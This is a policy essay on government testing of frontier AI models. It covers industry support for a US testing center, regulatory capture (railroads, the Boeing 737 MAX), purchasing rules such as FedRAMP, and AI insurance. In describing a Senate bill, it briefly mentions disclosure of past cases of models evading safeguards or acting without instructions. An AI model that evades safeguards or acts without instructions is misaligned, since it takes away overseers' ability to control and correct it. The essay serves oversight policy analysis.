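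By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including some that the company had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The post mentioned testing requirements but not CAISI, and it proposed that developers start writing shared safety standards "with or without government support". Such standards could complement a government tester, but developers could also use them as a substitute for one.

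Anthropic supports more government power than OpenAI does. While protesting the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers. If Congress created a process for blocking releases, Anthropic would need quick and competent testers, much as a drug company needs quick and competent FDA reviewers.

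Google and Microsoft have shown their support mostly by taking part. They signed the May agreements and joined Anthropic and Amazon in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help a government decide when a flaw justifies intervention. xAI also signed, which is the best evidence of its position, although its founder, Elon Musk, publicly backed California's AI safety bill in 2024.

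Meta was not among the companies in the 2024 or May 2026 announcements. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. This doesn't prove that Meta opposes voluntary American tests, but it has less invested in them than its rivals do.

Investors have opposed regulation more than they have opposed the center. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws it considered too strict. The fund began with more than $100 million, ten times the center's yearly budget. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win rules that favour it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, supports voluntary tests and urged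 the administration in 2025 to work with Congress to give CAISI and NIST enough resources, according to CIO Dive.

### What developers would defend and what they would let go

Developers have the strongest reason to defend a predictable testing process that officials across the government respect. They have known since June 2026 how the lack of one can harm them, and a single large developer might have enough at stake to lobby for it alone. Developers would probably also defend private access to weapons experts, which they cannot buy elsewhere. They would probably defend routine cybersecurity testing less strongly because they can use other testers.

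Public reports on American models have much weaker support. Publishing a model's failure hurts its developer immediately, while the benefit of making other companies' good results more credible is spread across the industry. A developer might welcome bad news about its rivals, but it can't expect the center to publish only that. OpenAI's blueprint calls for disclosure but leaves the developer to publish the findings. American companies have more reason to want the center's reports on Chinese models, because those reports can warn customers away from foreign competitors.

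Most developers, with Anthropic the main exception, would also accept the center losing any power to block releases. They have little reason to protect its freedom to choose what it investigates, particularly if it looks into problems they would rather handle themselves. If another agency offered the same expertise and a more dependable promise that the government would not halt a release, they could keep most of what they value without the center.

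## The risk of capture when the tested firms are the main defenders

*Capture* occurs when a public body comes to favor the interests of the firms it oversees over the public's. A testing body that depends on developers for its survival has a reason to work the way they prefer, by advising them privately and not publishing their failures.

A firm can capture an agency by giving or withholding money, jobs or political help. It can also steer officials who know only what it chooses to tell them. Officials who share an industry's training, friends and assumptions may come to see problems as the industry does, even if nobody bribes or misleads them.

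### The railroads and their regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One benefit industries seek is protection from new competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein had described a slower process in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his life cycle, a public campaign wins a new commission, which starts out fighting the industry. The public then loses interest, and the commission, left alone with the firms it regulates, grows passive and ends up protecting them.

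Bernstein's clearest example was the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Huntington (1952) traced the commission's decline to its choice of allies. Farmers and commercial shippers had demanded the commission, and the railroads resisted it for two decades. After the First World War, the worst abuses had ended and farmers had lost political influence, so the commission turned to the railroads for support.

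The railroads were strong defenders of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1950 the president proposed to concentrate the ICC's administrative powers in a chairman of his choosing. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan by 66 votes to 13. Almost identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission went through. But the Senate also rejected one for the Federal Communications Commission, which the railroads were not defending, so their lobbying may not fully explain the ICC vote.

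In return, the ICC supported regulating the railroads' new competitors. In 1932 it acknowledged that the demand for regulating trucks came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucking, but it endorsed regulation anyway. Congress put trucking under the ICC's control in 1935 over the objections of the main farm organisations. Huntington thought that its dependence on the railroads would ruin the commission as trucks and aircraft took business from them. The Supreme Court had upheld about 93% of the ICC's decisions in the late 1930s but only 74% in the late 1940s. Even so, the ICC lasted until 1995, so its alliance with the railroads may have impaired its work more than it shortened its existence.

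### What counts as proof

Historians often quote an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that an interested party's prediction is not evidence that it came true. They think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

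Their own standard has three parts. A person alleging capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the closest case, does not clearly meet the last requirement. They admit that the standard will miss some real capture, because firms rarely document their efforts to mislead or intimidate an official.

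Capture is also weak when an agency does less good than it should but the public is still better off with it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. Carpenter and Moss also describe *corrosive capture*, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. An AI testing body is more at risk of this than of being used to block a developer's competitors, because it has no licences to deny them.

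The halt to CAISI's public reports in 2026 does not meet their standard. It may have suited many developers, but nobody has shown that they asked for it.

### From a threat to a softer finding

A testing body that works through voluntary agreements can depend on developers for four things, and a developer can withhold any of them.

| What the body needs | How a developer could punish it | What an outsider might notice |
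|---|---|---|
| Access | Supply the next model late or with fewer internal details | Shorter tests, more caveats, models released untested |
| Money | Withhold a fee or stop lobbying for the budget | Fee accounts, silence at budget hearings |
| Staff | Hire the best testers, or let it be known that critics need not apply | Resignations and the testers' next employers |
| Political cover | Complain to a minister or the White House | Lobbying records, a sudden change of leadership |

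Suppose testers find that a new model's safeguards often fail. They send the developer a draft of their findings so that it can fix the problem. The developer disputes the method and mentions that its next model will be ready for testing in two months. It doesn't threaten to withhold that model, but the testing body's managers know that the testing agreement is not binding. They also remember how quickly officials dismissed CAISI's director in April 2026.

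The managers have to consider future tests as well as this one. If each critical report carried a 10% chance of losing that developer's cooperation, a body that published one such report on each of five developers would have a 41% chance of losing at least one.

The institution's staff can soften a finding without falsifying anything. They might narrow the test, describe the failures as limited, delay publication until the developer has fixed them, or share the result only with the developer. After this happens a few times, testers may stop proposing tests that cause trouble. The developer then has no need to object, and there is no record of it making a threat.

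Outsiders see only the final report, if one is published. A long gap between testing and publication can suggest capture, as can milder wording for one developer than for another with similar scores. But both can have innocent explanations. A delay, for example, may allow time to repair a dangerous flaw. Drafts and correspondence would be much better evidence, but they usually become public only through a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

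Softer testing eventually hurts the developers too. If pressure raised the share of unsafe models passing the moderate test in the earlier example from 40% to 70%, a pass would justify only 84% confidence, too little for the hospital that wanted 85%. But customers who hadn't heard about the change would still believe the old figure, so developers benefit from a softened test until somebody exposes it.

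### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its safety checking. These employees act for the FAA but stay on the company's payroll. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

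The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A panel of international aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented the MCAS software as a complete system, and that the FAA had been too little involved to understand it properly. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had not told the FAA that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. The committee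 also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

The 737 MAX case is strong evidence that relying on a firm for information is dangerous, but weaker evidence of deliberate capture. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a firm can deceive an agency without having captured it. Industry lobbied for the October 2018 law that widened delegation, but the FAA had already approved the MAX in 2017.

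The FAA had public funding, a legal right to information and the power to keep the aircraft on the ground, but too few of its own people understood what Boeing was building. An AI testing body with the same powers could fail in the same way if only the developer's staff knew which tests mattered.

### The evidence on AI companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that favour capture, all of which apply to AI: rapid change, firms that know more than officials, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Little research has yet examined whether capture has happened.

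For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts early that year. In 15 of them, experts said agenda-setting, which includes deciding which risks officials discuss and how to measure them, was an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. The experts worried mainly that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler stressed.

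Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to meet even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. None of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and much has changed since early 2024.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted corporate tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They counted disputed readings of copyright and privacy law as well as lobbying. The count shows that journalists report many kinds of corporate pressure, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does not measure how much capture occurs.

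*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers largely decide what outside evaluators test, how long they have and what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's, and disputes over publication soon followed. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, so they have an interest in stronger rules for it, but the developers' own accounts of government testing also show that developers control access.

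Public rankings are open to selective reporting too. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). If the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. The same study simulated a market in which an evaluator depended on developers for revenue. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share, but average safety fell only slightly. A simulation can't show how large these effects are in real markets.

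A shared outlook is harder to measure. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' staff, who often know one another and think about risk in similar ways. Turning to universities for evaluators may not help much. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Such ties make a shared outlook more likely, but they don't prove that anyone changed a finding.

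### Can rivals, buyers and critics provide a check?

A testing body with no industry support might not survive long enough for capture to matter. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) turned to the railroads for support because its original supporters had stopped backing it. A weakly captured tester may also still find flaws that would be missed if it shut down.

Developers also compete with one another, so one that has spent heavily on safeguards may complain if the tester goes easy on a rival. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors. It expects many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, to put pressure on a central AI regulator. The paper treats this pressure as a further danger, but competing demands would make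 it harder for developers alone to steer the regulator.

Capture may also be reversible. Weingast (1978) used a model of electoral politics to argue that a captured agency can recover when a large group of voters begins to care about its work again.

These checks work best when the groups want different things and can see what the agency is doing. Rival developers may disagree about who should face the hardest tests and still agree that poor results should stay private. Competition and customers also failed to protect the public from the 737 MAX's flaws. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to play down MCAS. Critics of an AI tester would also be unable to challenge reports they had never seen.

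### Remedies and their cost in industry support

A legal right of access would take away the developers' strongest means of retaliation. Britain had no law requiring evaluation as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes over access. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding information. Developers might respond by giving only what the law required, which could end the close cooperation that helped testers find flaws in 2025. Some would fight the law itself, but those that accepted it would still want expert advice and quick, competent testers, so the body would not necessarily lose much support.

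A duty to publish test results would prevent the institution's managers from burying a finding to avoid conflict with a developer, and it would make honest passes more valuable. But the institution would lose more support, because developers that expected to fail would no longer have the privacy that made testing attractive. A partial solution is to give the full report to the company and an oversight body, and to publish a shorter statement of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded and what they could not examine. The law could allow a fixed delay before publication so the company can make repairs, and let officials remove details that would help an attacker.

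Fees paid into a common pool would stop any one company from threatening a tester's income. If five developers each paid a tester $4 million directly, one that left would take a fifth of the money with it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies directly and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory fees that a separate administrator would collect and spend, without giving the companies or the evaluators a say. Developers could still lobby together for lower fees, and they would not have the negotiating role that helped win drug companies' support for user fees.

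Limits on moving between a testing body and the companies it tests would make testers less tempted to please a future employer. For two years after leaving, former FAA inspectors may not represent a company they oversaw in its dealings with the agency. Congress extended this rule to FAA engineers after the MAX crashes. A similar rule for AI testers would have little effect on developers' support for the testing body but could make recruitment even harder. In a brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel notes the same trade-off in lending staff between companies and government, which builds expertise but raises concerns about the revolving door. Barring testers from judging companies in which they or their families hold shares would do less harm to recruitment.

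The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes overseeing private auditors a more realistic role for them. Developers would no longer pick their own auditors, but their audit results would be more credible.

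The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies could choose whether to pay its fees. A company could still punish it by leaving, and the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to do so. The clearinghouse could also give developers a substitute for a government tester, and so less reason to defend the US center.

The order of these reforms also matters. If a legislature requires publication while testing is still voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can stop taking part. Creating a right of access first prevents this, but the institution will then need defenders outside the industry who want the reports enough to fight for them.

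## Government purchasing rules as a source of demand for testing

Government agencies that buy AI could defend a testing body, giving it support from outside the industry. Congress or the White House can give these agencies a stake in the body through a *procurement gate*, a rule that government may buy only products that have passed a given test. Vendors who want government contracts then have to pay for the test or at least cooperate with it. If the testing body closed, agencies could not buy new products and vendors could not sell them to the government, so both would have a reason to object.

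How strongly a vendor objects to a tester's closure depends partly on how long its test results stay valid. A vendor with a permanent certificate might even gain from the closure, because its competitors could no longer qualify. If certificates expire or cover only one version of a product, the vendor needs the tester to stay open. AI developers replace their models so often that they would regularly need new results under a purchasing rule that requires testing.

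Purchasing officials also get some protection from blame, since they can point to the test if a product later fails. But federal law restricts their use of public money for lobbying campaigns, so they can defend the institution mainly inside government, for example in budget talks. Vendors and their trade groups can lobby Congress openly.

### How FedRAMP won a statute

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has done this kind of screening for more than a decade. It checks the security of cloud services, which run on a vendor's computers and reach users over the internet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs the program. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, told agencies to use only cloud services that FedRAMP had cleared.

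Under FedRAMP's original process, a vendor usually looked for an agency willing to sponsor it. The vendor paid an accredited private assessor to test the service against a list of security requirements, then fixed the problems the assessor found. The sponsor reviewed the results and approved the service for its own use, and FedRAMP staff checked the file. Other agencies could then reuse most of that work. Services in wide demand could instead go through a board of three large agencies.

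FedRAMP grew slowly. GSA (2021) counted one approved provider after the first year and 280 after ten years. FedRAMP (2023) announced its 300th approved service that April, and MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 in the program's online marketplace in spring 2026.

| Date | Approved providers or services |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 |
| December 2021 | 280 |
| April 2023 | 300 |
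| October 2024 | just over 350 |
| Spring 2026 | 502 |

Agencies' use of these approvals grew faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 24 large agencies used 390 approvals in June 2017 and 1,478 in April 2023. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) implies that each approved service had about five agency users by then. Reusing a review can save an agency a lot of time. An Agriculture Department official quoted in Nextgov's *How FedRAMP Keeps Getting Faster* (2017) had reused 60 to 80% of an earlier review, which cut months from a process that could take two years.

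Eight vendors told GAO that they had spent about $12.4 million in total on getting approved, with individual costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million. If their average of $1.55 million held for all 502 services, vendors would have spent roughly $780 million. The true figure could be quite different, because the sample is small and four of the eight left out the cost of their own labour and contractors.

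Some of those vendors helped turn the memorandum into law. In 2019 Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a Republican who later became Trump's chief of staff, wrote a bill to establish the program by statute. A cloud security company that already had FedRAMP approval wrote to both men in support. The House passed the bill, and in *Floor Remarks* Connolly proposed adding it to the defence bill for fiscal 2021, but it did not become law that time. *House passes FedRAMP bill designed to address concerns from Senate lawmakers* (Friedman, 2022) reports that by September 2022 the House had passed FedRAMP legislation three times in one two-year session.

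Washington Technology's *Defense policy bill features FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022) reported that trade groups and technology companies pressed Congress to include the act in that year's defence bill. One of the groups, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, told lawmakers that FedRAMP "could continue to thrive" with a statute and more money, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Tech group urges lawmakers to include FISMA, FedRAMP legislation in final NDAA*. President Biden signed the bill on December 23, 2022.

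By then, FedRAMP had operated under a memorandum for 11 years. Lewis estimates that an agency created by executive action has about a 46% chance of surviving that long. The vendors' support probably helped, but so did Connolly, who kept reintroducing the bill for three years and fits Wilson's description of a political entrepreneur. FedRAMP also never faced a president who wanted to close it, so its survival tested its defenders less than the consumer bureau's did.

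### What the vendors wanted next

Within six weeks of the law, the Alliance for Digital Innovation asked officials to make approval easier, according to Nextgov's *Software industry group offers FedRAMP wishlist to OMB, GSA* (2023). Companies wanted to keep the approval requirement but also wanted faster approval.

The strongest evidence that a purchasing requirement creates pressure comes from 2024. That July, OMB replaced the 2011 policy, and the approval route through the three-agency board closed before a new one was ready. Officials did not waive the requirement, so vendors who had already spent money on that route were stuck, and they complained to Congress. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) then complained to the administration that the companies faced "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs".

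Their support did not secure the program's funding. FedRAMP (2025) described the program as in crisis by October 2024, less than two years after the law. Its budget had fallen because temporary pandemic funds had run out, nearly 90 services were waiting for approval, and decisions often took more than a year.

FedRAMP's staff spent much of the next year clearing the backlog. They completed 144 approvals in fiscal 2025, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, more than five times the previous yearly average, and cut the final review to under 30 days. Part of the change was that reviewers stopped trying to remove every risk themselves and instead checked that agencies had enough information to make their own decisions. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it moves responsibility to agencies that often lack security staff.

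In March 2025 GSA announced a replacement process called FedRAMP 20x, which uses measurable security indicators that software can check instead of long written descriptions. In January 2026 FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route for some vendors without an agency sponsor and a quicker start for low-risk services that had passed other security assessments. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all vendors and set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old process. FedRAMP says existing approvals will stay active until at least the end of 2028, so companies that invested in the old system have some time to move.

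The program's statute also expires in December 2027, five years after enactment, according to FedRAMP's text of the law. MeriTalk puts the expiry three months earlier, at the end of fiscal 2027. Representative James Walkinshaw said in July 2026 that members of both parties were working on a renewal. He wanted Congress to check whether the program could recruit enough technical staff and to require regular meetings with industry. Companies can use the renewal to reshape the program, as drug companies do with renewals of the FDA's fee law.

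### Three decades of certifying encryption

NIST, which houses the US center, has run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program since 1995. The program certifies the hardware and software that encrypt data inside other products. A vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module against a federal standard, FIPS 140. NIST and a Canadian security agency then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. NIST has no power to ban a product, but federal law and policy require agencies to use validated encryption for sensitive unclassified data and treat unvalidated encryption as no protection.

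Agency heads could once waive federal encryption standards, but the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 removed that power. Certificates normally last five years and cover particular versions of a product, so vendors have to return for more testing. FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for federal use, also requires compliant encryption, so the two requirements reinforce each other. Two companies told GAO that they had to change how their cloud services encrypted data to meet the newest version of the standard.

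The program has outlasted five changes of party in the White House, but in recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for a certificate. A company that fixes a flaw may also have to choose for a while between the repaired version and the certified one. An AI testing body would face both problems more often.

Encryption is also easier to certify than AI, because AI tests go out of date much faster. NIST approved one version of FIPS 140 in 2001 and its successor in 2019, so laboratories and vendors had 18 years to learn what passing required.

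### What agencies must check before buying AI

FedRAMP already covers many AI products. In November 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first to earn the new mid-level approval under the final rules. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held approvals from the pilot phase, and Anthropic was among the companies applying. But FedRAMP examines whether a service protects the government's data. A model could pass and still help someone design a biological weapon, so the program does not make buyers need the US center.

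Three OMB memoranda from 2025 set broader rules for AI:

- M-25-21, from April, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. This means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the likely impact and monitor the system afterwards.
- M-25-22, issued the same day, covers contracts. It tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.
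- M-26-04, from December, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies buying language models must require vendors to follow principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and must collect documents about how the models work.

None of the three requires an evaluation by the US center. Under M-25-21, an agency can do the testing itself. If it cannot see inside a vendor's model, it can query the model and study the answers, or ask the vendor to run a test. These checks measure how well a system does a particular job, such as screening benefit claims. In its work on hacking and weapons, the center studies what a model could help anyone do, which a benefits office has little reason to investigate.

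### OpenAI's proposed gate

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would come closer to creating demand for the center. OpenAI wants agencies to ban frontier AI systems from government devices unless the systems have had a "recognized safety evaluation". Evaluators would examine each system as the customer receives it, with its safeguards in place. In sensitive settings, agencies would also refuse to buy other companies' products built on unevaluated frontier models. Software firms and defence contractors that build on OpenAI's or Google's models would then also have a stake in testing.

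The word "recognized" leaves open who does the evaluating. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, as the center was then called, both test models and certify private assessors. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the company preferred CAISI as the government's evaluator, while the White House had turned to the National Security Agency. If vendors could also qualify for government contracts with certificates from private assessors or the NSA, they would have less reason to defend CAISI.

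Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), who analysed the blueprint for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, called the purchasing rule one of the blueprint's more enforceable parts because the government controls its own buying and needs no new legal authority. But the rule depends on things that do not yet exist, including agreed evaluation methods and a pool of qualified assessors. For example, researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Until they do, officials would not know which evaluations to recognise. The rule might also limit the government to a few established companies.

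This objection is strongest against a gate that covers every severe risk at once. A narrower gate could start with hacking, where testers can at least observe whether a model breaks into a system, and add other risks as the methods improve. Someone would still have to decide what score is good enough, which the US center does not do now.

Khan also questioned whether AI needs FedRAMP's private assessors. FedRAMP uses them because it has hundreds of services to check. There are about five frontier developers, so government staff could test the models directly. This might be quicker, and it would avoid assessors taking money from the companies they judge. Direct testing would also make the center harder to replace, since vendors could not get an acceptable result anywhere else.

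An October 2026 Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would have the Pentagon impose reporting duties on companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the companies would disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would certify the information at least every 90 days and report incidents such as theft within 72 hours.

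The bill would use purchasing power to obtain information, but mostly from the companies themselves. The Pentagon would then have a reason to want honest reports, though the center would gain only if the Pentagon asked it to check them.

### Ways round a gate

Agencies have often ignored FedRAMP. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies that GAO surveyed said they did not always use the program, and together they reported using 247 cloud services that it had not approved. Nine agencies still reported using such services in early fiscal 2023. OMB had made the program mandatory but had not properly checked whether agencies complied.

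Officials can also move the test to a later stage. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff that vendors did not need existing FedRAMP approval to win a cloud contract (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This lets new companies compete, but once a department has chosen a product, it will find it harder to reject that product for failing the test. M-25-21 also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive the testing requirement in writing if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

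A buyer under pressure has good reasons to use these exceptions. An official who insists on a test has to explain the delay now, while the harm the test could prevent may never happen or may fall on another agency. The Pentagon's leaders want advanced models in use quickly, and a long queue at the testing body would strengthen their case for a waiver. A testing requirement therefore protects the testing body best if it has enough staff to test models without long delays.

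The government can also exclude a company for reasons unrelated to any test. Anthropic's work with the center did not protect it in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, and Anthropic was not one of them. A vendor that expects to be excluded for other reasons will see less value in passing a test. It may also fear that officials would use a poor result as an excuse to punish it, and prefer a private tester whose findings it can keep confidential.

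### The federal share of AI revenue

Federal sales are probably a small part of a leading AI developer's business. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, Vincent reports. OpenAI and Anthropic initially offered civilian agencies a year of access for $1. No public figure covers all federal purchases of AI, including those made through cloud companies and contractors.

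A generous estimate assumes that a developer earns the full $200 million in one year and another $200 million from the rest of the government. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so $400 million would have been 3% of it. The largest developers have since grown several times over. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, government sales of $400 million would be 0.8% of the total, and sales of $100 million would be 0.2%. About 1% of revenue seems a reasonable central guess, with a likely range of 0.2% to 3%.

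A share that small can still justify some lobbying. If the developer keeps a quarter of its $400 million in federal sales as profit, it has $100 million a year at stake. If it also thinks there is a 95% chance that officials would waive the rule if the testing body closed, its expected loss from closure is $5 million. That equals the insurer's stake in the earlier example and is just enough to justify a $200,000 lobbying campaign. But a campaign to abolish the rule might protect the same sales and also spare the developer from being tested.

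The government's share of developers' sales is too small to make them accept everything a testing body might want. A company that expected a published failure to cost it more than 1% of its commercial sales would do better to give up the government's business than to take the test. Requiring testing for government purchases might therefore help keep the center open but do little to bring back its public reports.

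Companies that get most of their revenue from federal contracts would have much more to lose. A defence contractor that builds its products on a frontier model cannot easily replace the government with other customers. If agencies could buy those products only after a testing body had evaluated the model inside them, the contractor would need that body to stay open and the model's developer to cooperate with it.

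## Insurers, auditors and companies that use the standards

An insurer that covers a hospital's use of AI may have to pay if the hospital's model fails, so it could gain from government testing without selling anything to the government. Auditors and companies that follow federal AI standards also have commercial reasons to value outside measurement. All three groups could help defend a public testing body, but they can get much of what they need from other sources.

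### Why AI is hard to insure

An insurer prices a policy by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much. Insurers have decades of claims for car accidents but very few for AI, and those vary enormously in size. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report, lists losses ranging from C$812, for a false answer by an Air Canada chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, most answers reflected opinion because insurers collected so little data.

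Many policies could also produce claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies for $12,000 each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year out of $120 million in premiums, and it would face more than 130 claims in fewer than one year in 300. But if every customer uses the same AI model and one defect would trigger every policy, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but it would take 83 years of premiums to cover the bad year.

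A public tester could help an insurer judge how likely a widely used model is to fail, but it would help less with the risk of a particular customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, filed a *Response to Consultation* with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In it, AIUC says that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a bank or other financial firm has set it up safely. A chatbot that can issue refunds, for instance, carries risks that the same model doesn't carry when it only answers questions.

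The US center's work overlaps most with cyber insurance, because the center measures AI models' hacking ability and cyber insurers pay for break-ins. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that attackers now exploit a software flaw within about 10 hours of its disclosure, down from more than two years in 2018. Cyber insurers would want to know which models have made this possible and how well those models' safeguards work.

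### Exclusions and the first AI policies

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by preparing to exclude it from their ordinary policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors.

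CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of filings, according to a press report that CSIS cites, or just over 41%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big I, a trade group for insurance agents. Big I puts outright refusals below 1%, so filings still under review may explain some of the gap. But approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and in July a Verisk executive did not know how many insurers had adopted the new wording.

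Insurers can exclude AI risks from their policies, which costs less than measuring them. An insurer that does this has no AI risk to price, so it loses little if a public tester closes. But in a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted protection against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

A few companies have begun to sell AI insurance. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays out when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla AI insures customers for up to $25 million against errors such as false answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. These limits are small for a large company. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

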